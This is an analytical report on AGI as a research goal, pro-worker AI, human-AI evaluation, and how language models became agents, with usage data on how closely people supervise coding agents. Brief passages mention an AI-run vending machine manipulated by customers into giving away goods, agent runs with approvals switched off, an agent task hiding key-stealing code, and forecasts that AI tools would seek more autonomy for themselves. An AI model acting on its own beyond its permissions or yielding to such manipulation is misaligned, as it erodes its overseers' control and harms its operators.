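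Excellent automation becomes a problem for workers if it keeps spreading to more tasks. If people kept only one task in ten, output would have to reach $800 million for them to earn $80 million. New tasks could restore labor's share of income, but an AGI could do most of those too.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American data and found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because machines displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly. They inferred this from industry-level figures and did not observe the tasks themselves. Nearly all of that automation came before language models, so the results show how earlier machines affected wages, not how AI will.

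### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that imitating people has since been the goal, stated or not, of thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. As machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without that power can no longer change the arrangement. If AI instead makes workers more productive and their work is still needed, they can insist on a share of what they help produce.

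Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less wealth. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time, such as making pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but no antibiotics or airplanes. Most of the later rise in living standards came from things nobody in ancient Greece was making.

That is a good argument against aiming only at jobs people already do, but it doesn't show that people must take part in the new ones. GraphCast's forecasts and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were both new, and software produced them without a person approving each step. Brynjolfsson's objection to autonomy therefore depends on bargaining power, because his argument about higher output only counts against imitation.

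He blames the preference for imitation on three groups. Technologists like a target that is easy to state and hard to reach. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the job around new abilities. Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. A company with a thousand employees and a billion dollars in profit pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax, while a company with the same profit and no employees generates neither tax. Of the three reasons, only the technologists' depends on how the field describes its aims.

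### Pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) have since tried to define the alternative. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology. The first makes workers faster, as an electric cable stripper does for an electrician. The second improves an existing machine, as when the stripper is made lighter and quicker. The third replaces the worker, as a cable-laying robot replaces the electrician. The fourth creates work that requires new expertise, as fiber optics and computer networks do. The fifth lets less trained workers do what experts did before. Their example is the fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen, which used to require a blood sample and a laboratory.

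Only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker by their definition. A faster electrician might earn more, but if every electrician becomes faster, the price of wiring a house may fall by more than the amount of work rises. The fingertip clip helps medical technicians but competes with the laboratory. A trial showing that AI makes people more productive therefore does not show that it will raise their pay.

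Three hypothetical maintenance tools show how much a tool's effect on workers depends on its design. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person with a screwdriver exactly what to do. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained aircraft mechanic, who decides what to do. The third helps aircraft mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a field where they would compete with few experts. With the hard-hat tool, the worker contributes only manual labor and the airline has no reason to pay for a mechanic's training, although the tool might pass for augmentation because a person still does the physical work.

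Acemoglu and colleagues also describe tools already in use. At the electrical company Schneider Electric, a language model drafts maintenance reports that engineers correct, and each report reportedly takes half as long as before. There are no data on how the tool affected wages. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that turns typed messages into speech and replies into text, so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These couriers had received lower customer ratings than others, and the chatbot closed the gap.

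The three economists expect AI to do better as a collaborator than alone in most expert work, because a system that works alone must be almost flawless, while an adviser need not be. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor even though it doesn't always give the right answer. As one example of delegation going wrong, they cite an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations. The argument holds wherever a person can spot the adviser's mistakes at a reasonable cost. It weakens as the systems make fewer mistakes, just as a $6 review stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough.

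The economist Joshua Gans shares the authors' wish for technology that makes incomes more equal, but he complained that after reading their paper he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was. Some of their own examples support his complaint. They approve of an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results by camera, but not of the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little in technology, and say the difference is in the intention. They also admit that employers might profit more from the cleaners' assistant if they used it the way Amazon uses its app.

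An official deciding which tools to subsidize would have trouble applying a definition that depends on an employer's intentions. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that millions of business decisions shape what technology does to jobs, and that no government plan can predict them. This is a reason to distrust policies that try to pick particular tools, but it is a weaker objection to removing a tax advantage that already favors machines, because that wouldn't require predicting which tools will help workers.

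### From a stated aim to a product

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires generality, since the systems must do most kinds of work, and it explicitly requires autonomy, but it doesn't mention independent goals. A system that let nurses do much of what doctors do would not count as AGI, no matter how many patients it helped, because it would still need the nurses. If managers use the definition to decide which projects matter, such a system will have trouble getting staff and computers.

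Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, quoted that definition beside the aims of two other leading laboratories. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" and use it to solve everything else, and Yann LeCun's goal for Facebook's laboratory was "human-level AI". Siddarth and colleagues saw all three as committed to AI that competes with people, works without them and, as a result, concentrates money and decisions in a few hands. A laboratory that measures success by what a machine does alone will put more computing power into the machine and involve as few people as possible.

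Their main example of concentrated funding was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which they connected with the language model GPT-3, developed by a company of about 150 employees. They wanted funders to put more into approaches that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. The investment's aim is hard to separate from a business plan, because OpenAI described the money in 2019 as support for building AGI but also made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology developed along the way.

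Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers who say they are working toward AGI often mean different things, and that the shared term hides their disagreement. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. For example, a team building software to pay invoices has to decide who approves an unusual one, while a team building a general office agent can leave that decision to the customer, who may not realize it needs to be made. The paper recommends replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

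Part of this criticism goes too far, since general models are most useful for tasks that nobody listed beforehand. But a developer can build a general model and still specify what each product should do, who will use it and when it should stop.

### Scoring people and AI together

Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this convention steers the field toward replacing people, because developers work on whatever the tests reward.

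Suppose one model scores 90 on a test by itself and 91 when a person uses it. Another scores 80 by itself but 95 with a person, because it explains its reasoning and flags uncertain answers. An ordinary leaderboard ranks the first model higher, so its developers get the attention and the customers, even though the second would lead a ranking of human-AI pairs. Kulveit's group cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making a model as accurate as possible on its own could make the team do worse, because people found it harder to predict when a complex model would be wrong.

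Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson had made a similar proposal in 2025, under the name "centaur evaluations". *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on real labor-market tasks, describes these as tests in which people and AI systems solve problems together and the score shows how much the AI added to what people could do. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting online workers, running permanent competitions, and using randomized trials to measure how changing either the person or the AI affects a team's results. The two mainly want human work to keep its economic value. Kulveit's group also hopes that team scores would encourage abilities that current tests neglect, such as asking a good question or helping the user learn.

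How people use a model can matter as much as which model they use. Kulveit's group describes a writing study by Chen and Chan in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them, because they stuck too closely to it. Testing the model alone would not have shown either effect.

The main objection to testing people and AI together is that it takes more time and money. A developer can run a new model on thousands of stored questions overnight, while a study with people requires recruitment, payment and often approval from an ethics board. Participants also differ from one another and get better with practice, so a team's score can rise although the model hasn't changed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose running the stored questions on every new model, using simulated users for early work on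 how people and AI share a task, and saving real participants for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably don't get tired or make biased judgments the way people do, and that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need thorough testing on their own.

Joint scoring wouldn't always favor keeping people involved. In chess, it would have favored including human players for years, then shown that they no longer improved on the engine's moves. This makes it useful for finding out which work needs people, but unreliable as a way to protect jobs.

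Companies already collect some information on how people and AI divide work. In a recent edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's software classified 52% of tasks as augmentation, up from 47% in 2025. These figures describe how people used the product but don't measure how well they did, so they can't replace a test.

### Whether the aim or the profit comes first

None of this proves that developers would build different systems if they described their goal differently. Mission statements are evidence of what laboratories want people to believe they are doing. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that an "ideological vision" of AGI shapes what companies and funding agencies work on. But they concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how effort is divided between automation and pro-worker tools, and they rely on anecdotes and an informal reading of the market.

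The rival explanation is that developers build what works and what customers will pay for, then describe the result as a step toward AGI. Customers pay well for labor savings because wages are a large expense, and savings are easier to forecast than sales of a product nobody has invented yet. Engineers also make the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which suits systems that work alone. Acemoglu's group considers a version of this explanation, that pro-worker AI might be infeasible or less profitable, and doubts that it is a complete explanation.

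The market may automate too much even if firms care only about profit and hold no beliefs about human-like intelligence. Suppose a firm pays a worker $80,000 a year for a job that a machine can do equally well for $70,000, and the worker could earn only $60,000 elsewhere. Replacing the worker saves the firm $10,000 a year but costs the worker $20,000, so the two together are $10,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

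In 1962 Licklider, who believed in partnership between people and computers, took charge of computing research at ARPA, the American military's research agency. He used its money to support interactive computing, including Engelbart's laboratory, which went on to build the mouse and an early system for editing documents together on screen. His funding changed what engineers built years before there was a market for it. The case shows that a funder's aim can have an effect of its own when the funder doesn't need to make a profit, but it is weaker evidence about companies that must repay investors.

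Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the decades when fashion delayed the neural networks behind today's AI, as most researchers neglected them and companies invested heavily in hand-written expert systems. But they also cite Sara Hooker's argument that neural networks recovered when suitable hardware became widely available, which gives technical opportunity more weight than anyone's stated aims. Their term "goal lottery" allows for both explanations, since it covers goals that researchers adopt because of luck or financial incentives instead of merit.

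Recent events also complicate the claim that aiming at AGI crowds out augmentation. OpenAI followed GPT-3 with ChatGPT, which millions of people first used as a tool. Schneider Electric's tool for engineers, one of the best examples of pro-worker AI, also runs on a large language model. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves write that pro-worker AI is a different vision for using existing and emerging technology rather than a fundamentally different technology. If so, a laboratory's mission may matter less than the decisions of the companies that turn its models into products.

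The aim of human-like AI probably has the most influence on decisions that profit does little to guide, such as which benchmark to publish or which research project to fund with a grant. This could be tested by introducing a prominent leaderboard for human-AI teams without changing what customers pay. If developers then trained their models to ask better questions, researchers' choice of what to measure would have an effect apart from profit. If developers ignored the leaderboard until customers asked about it, profit would look like the stronger explanation.

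### Famous problems in mathematics

Solving a famous mathematical problem brings an AI company publicity, but its customers rarely need the theorem. Mathematics is therefore a useful case for studying how a benchmark affects a field.

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in Leiden the previous September (Leiden University, 2026). Michael Harris, who helped write it, said in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that mathematicians of every outlook worried about publicity that distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding. The Next Web reports that the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. The declaration also calls for publicly owned computing facilities,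 so that researchers need not depend on those companies.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, Terence Tao discussed why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). On September 11, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

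A proof can establish that a statement is true without teaching anyone much. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. They used a computer to work through more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were disappointed to learn so little about why the theorem is true.

Mathematicians made solving famous open problems a benchmark before AI companies adopted it. David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its million-dollar prizes a century later. Those lists worked well when only people could solve the problems, because every solution came with at least one person who understood it and could teach it. An AI system can now produce a solution before anyone understands it, so companies can meet the benchmark without producing the human understanding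 that used to come with it.

OpenAI kept working on famous problems after the medalists' statement. In October it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus. The post's title, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the medalists' goal, but they had objected to using achievements of this kind as a yardstick.

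Profit and ease of checking help explain the choice of problems. Proving a famous theorem is good advertising, and Lean can verify a proof without a mathematician having to judge whether it is interesting. A test closer to the medalists' goal would measure whether mathematicians who studied an AI's proof could then solve related problems they couldn't solve before. Testing each result this way would take months of experts' time, so a company that wants quick results has a strong reason to keep counting solved problems.

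## 2020 to 2026: how language models became agents, and where users let them act

A language model only produces text, so it can write "pay invoice 4471" but can't pay the invoice on its own. Over about five years, developers turned language models into agents by adding a loop of ordinary code, access to other software, a form of memory and a new kind of training.

### From predicting text to taking actions

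OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was strictly a tool. A user typed the start of a passage and the model continued it, up to a combined limit of about 1,500 words. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, used a descendant of GPT-3 to suggest the next lines of a program, which the programmer accepted or ignored.

A text predictor can choose actions because people have written so many of them down. The text it learns from includes records of programmers at work, in which a command is followed by the computer's response and then by another command. If a record ends with an error message about a missing file, a likely continuation is a command that searches for the file. A scaffold runs that command and adds the real response to the record:

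```
transcript = task
repeat:
    reply = model(transcript)
    if reply contains no command: show reply and stop
    if approvals are on: wait until the user accepts
    result = run(command in reply)
    transcript = transcript + reply + result
```

The model still only predicts text, but the scaffold treats some of that text as instructions. Switching approvals off skips a single line.

In December 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, an early language model agent made by training GPT-3 to search the web and follow links before answering a question. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between writing a few words of reasoning and taking an action. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get a model to do this, without changing its weights.

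ChatGPT came out a month later and made language models famous as tools. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a hobby project called AutoGPT put that model in a loop, with instructions to break a user's goal into smaller tasks and carry them out. It attracted enormous attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps. The loop was easy to write, but the model made too many mistakes for long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. With a 0.1% chance, it would finish 90%.

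Memory was another obstacle, because the transcript grows with every step and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. By early 2024 Google had a model that could take in a million word fragments, about 500 times GPT-3's limit. Scaffolds also have the model summarize older parts of the transcript, or save notes to a file and read them later. Neither method changes the model's weights, as training would.

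Reinforcement learning then made the models better at the individual steps. Because one score covers every action in an attempt, a model that practices fixing known bugs can learn habits that help only later in the attempt, such as rerunning the tests after every change or dropping an approach that isn't working. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) showed how much this kind of training could improve performance on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers extended it to longer tasks that involve operating software. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, that spring.

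Coding agents then spread quickly. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The longest runs now last for days. According to Anthropic, Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

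### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and record how long each one takes. They then run each agent on the same tasks, six times per task, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. A simple version of the curve is

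*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

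Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of nearly five hours. The following January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks and they were expensive to calibrate.

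On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the earlier chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

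Outside analysts have checked the method and trust the trend more than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas longer ones get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

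A long horizon is also weak evidence that a model can do an ordinary job. METR's testers started each task with no background, like a new hire, and most of the tasks had a clear goal that a computer could score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

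### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best public record of how much freedom users give agents. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

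Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble or stepping in to change direction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

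Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the stops that Anthropic sampled, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to request approval before an action. Much of what people contribute to a session is therefore deciding what they want, which they would still have to do if the agent never needed approval.

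Anthropic concluded that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and cited Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon as support. But a five-hour horizon means that the agent fails about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. On the simple curve above, with *b* equal to 1, the same agent reaches 95% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 3 minutes. These figures are rough, since METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure 99% reliability, but they suggest that many users who watch closely are responding sensibly to the error rate. Data from Anthropic's own staff support its conclusion better. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

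### Chat, business use and the effect of the product

Anthropic's Economic Index covers a wider range of work. It uses software to sort conversations by how the user and the model divide the task. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only passes back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with the model, learns from it or has it check something. Businesses mostly use the model through an API, which lets their own software call it automatically.

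| Period | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not reported |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | Slightly higher | No figure in the main report | Automation "decreased sharply" |

In the August figures, chat users seemed to be moving toward handing over whole tasks. Three months later, the automated share had fallen back. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory had encouraged people to work with the model for longer. It still thought the underlying trend was toward automation, because the automated share remained higher than a year earlier.

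The drop in business automation in the March report is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect a change in the sample rather than companies taking work back from their agents. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small calls, each of which Anthropic's software classifies separately. Anthropic also reported that API use was still far more likely than chat to consist of simple delegation, and that two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and market trading, had at least doubled their share in three months.

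The March report also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to go back and forth with Claude, although Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. Their conversations succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned to use Claude better, or the people who got little from it may have left.

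The June 2026 edition compared the same kinds of output across products. Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on 26 of 31 kinds of output, with an average gap of 0.37 points. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. For a blog post, the typical chat or Cowork conversation had 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

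Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used the same class of model, Sonnet. A company may therefore be able to change how much people delegate by changing the product around a model. But the two products had different users, and someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may already prefer to delegate. Randomly assigning similar people to the two products would separate the product's effect from the users' preferences.

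### What the usage data leave out

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells agents and used its own model, Claude, to do most of the classifying. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. In the autonomy study, 73% of tool calls (single uses of software by an agent) seemed to involve a person in some way, but Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

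The logs also miss failed deployments, because a company that tries an agent and gives up stops producing data. They do not show whether an agent made its owner any money. Heavy use is evidence of demand, but customers may be experimenting, or paying for agents that cost more than they save. There is less independent evidence, and it suggests that agents have less autonomy. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that agents in everyday business use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

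Users want both kinds of AI. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 customers, over half hoped for an economy in which people work with AI on meaningful things, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. The respondents were regular Claude users, so their answers don't measure what employers or the wider public want.

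Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around the software. If so, a firm can't judge an agent just by giving it one employee's old tasks, and some trials may disappoint because of how the firm arranged the work.

### Work that draws autonomy and work that resists it

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding takes many small steps, so counting tool calls overstates its share of all the work agents do. Coding probably leads mainly because software is easy to test, which is the reason Engelbart gave in 1962 for starting with programmers. Users can therefore trust an agent without reading every line of its code. In law or medicine, checking an answer may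 take nearly as much expertise as producing it, and AI developers have no quick way to score answers for training.

Programmers can also undo most mistakes by going back to an earlier version of the code. Across all fields, only 0.8% of the tool calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That fits Horvitz's rule from 1999, under which software can act on weaker evidence when the user can easily reverse the result. Anthropic's examples of work with unusually high risk or autonomy show a similar pattern, with both scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

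| Work | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Anthropic picked these groups for their extreme scores, so the pattern is clearer than it would be in a random sample. Some of the work may also have been simulated, because Anthropic can't see, for example, whether a trade went through. The riskiest group, which involved hiding code that steals access keys, had an autonomy score of 8.0, but Anthropic thinks many of these cases were security tests.

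People seem to give agents more autonomy on long, complex tasks partly because approving every step is impractical. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If a task has 300 steps and each approval takes 10 seconds, the approvals alone take 50 minutes. Yet Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks, which makes oversight of them more valuable.

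High wages give firms a reason to use AI, but the usage data don't clearly show that they lead people to supervise it less. In the June data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those from the worst-paid third. Users also took about one and a half times as many turns in them, so both the model and the person did more work. Anthropic has also found that people in poorer countries use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they do.

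Work is hard to delegate to an autonomous AI when it depends on unwritten knowledge, or when people can't say in advance what a good result looks like. In Anthropic's survey, the tasks that customers thought AI would never do mostly involved judgment, context, building trust or managing people. Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their job that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. METR's failed attempts to get useful new tests from models are consistent with these responses. McCrory noted in Fortune (2026) that Claude did not handle all of the tasks in any occupation.

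### When agents wait for people

Anthropic builds agents and uses them for nearly everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The bottleneck was human attention, because agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

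This is close to the situation Gwern Branwen predicted from Amdahl's law in 2016. In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. An agent twice as fast would shorten the session only to 90 minutes, while halving the wait would shorten it to 60. But the waiting doesn't necessarily reduce output much, because an employee can direct other agents in the meantime. The waiting also isn't all for approvals, since an agent may be waiting for an answer or its next instruction.

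Employees responded partly by supervising their agents in bulk. The share of their interactive sessions spent building monitoring tools and managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even nontechnical staff half the working week, so the people nominally in charge of the work could not know most of what it contained.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A programmer can direct the work without writing any code, for example by describing a change, rejecting the agent's first attempt and accepting the second.

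At one of the companies best able to automate its own programming, agents finished only 12% of changes without help. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much each person contributed to the rest, so a one-sentence correction and a week of design work could count equally. The figures also don't show whether the 12% were important changes or routine updates.

### The forecasts of 2012 and 2016 against the record

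| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: general AI will be a tool by default | GPT-3 and ChatGPT began as tools, and developers turned their successors into agents | Right at first |
| Tallinn: a trivial program can turn a tool into an agent | A short loop was enough to make an agent, but not a reliable one | Right about the code |
| Karnofsky: good displays will let people see how a system reaches its answers | Developers can explain only small parts of what a large network does | Wrong; Yudkowsky was closer |
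| Karnofsky: programmers will understand intelligence before they build it | Developers trained networks whose methods they could not have written down | Wrong |
| Armstrong: capable tools will recommend more autonomy for themselves | Users widened permissions as they gained experience, and Claude Code asked more questions on harder tasks | Unsettled |
| Gwern: competition will push people out of the process | Many programmers stopped approving each step but still direct the work | Partly right |
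| Gwern: systems that act will become more capable | Reinforcement learning added a great deal, but only after training on existing text | Partly right |

Karnofsky predicted how people would use general AI better than he predicted how developers would build it. His default picture held for roughly the first five years after GPT-3. In 2012 he also said that developers could drop particular human reviews once experience showed that a system worked, and experienced Claude Code users have done much the same. But he underestimated how soon broad systems would act as well as advise. Yudkowsky expected designers to leave people out wherever human advice was slow or expensive, which fits with people being less involved in long tasks.

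In 2023, a commenter gave agents until 2028 to take long series of actions without human involvement. OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem and Claude's 11-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem have already met that test in mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

Gwern's economic argument has held up best in software, where work is easiest to check. Economic pressure has led users there to drop many individual approvals, but people still choose what to build, supply context and correct mistakes. The usage data can't show whether this arrangement will last or end as agents become more reliable. A steady fall in the 88% at DeepMind would support Gwern's argument. If it stays high while the models keep improving, people are probably doing more than checking for errors.

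Neither the commercial work nor the long mathematical runs required independent goals, since users and companies assigned the tasks. Counts of sessions and tool calls can't show whether training can also produce goals that nobody assigned.

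## 2023 to 2026: measured productivity with and without people in the loop

Anthropic's usage data measure how much work people hand to AI, but not whether they get more done. To measure productivity, researchers compare similar work done with and without AI, ideally choosing at random who may use it or for which tasks. Most of these trials have tested assistants, whose output a person can read before using it. Researchers usually test agents by grading finished jobs, so the gains from assistance and delegation are hard to compare.

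### Support staff and writers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The workers answered technical questions from businesses, and their employer gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that a worker could send, edit or ignore. The researchers compared workers who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that they found the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%. New and less skilled workers gained most, and the most experienced gained little.

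The gain was mainly in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that average customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed in the earlier study. The assistant in that earlier study seems to have spread the best workers' methods to the others, which would explain why the best had little to gain. At Alibaba, there were signs that an assistant can disrupt how top performers work, so an average gain can hide losses among a firm's best staff.

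Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023) reprints the summary of an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. A random half could use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. At that speed, a person can finish about 1.7 times as many such tasks in a day.

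The tasks were short and came with everything the writer needed. Noy says in MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that real jobs may see smaller gains because people have to write prompts and check facts. An early version of the paper reported that about two thirds of the participants using ChatGPT submitted its first draft unedited. Much of the gain therefore came from delegation, although researchers usually cite the experiment as evidence for assistance.

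### Stories that improve and converge

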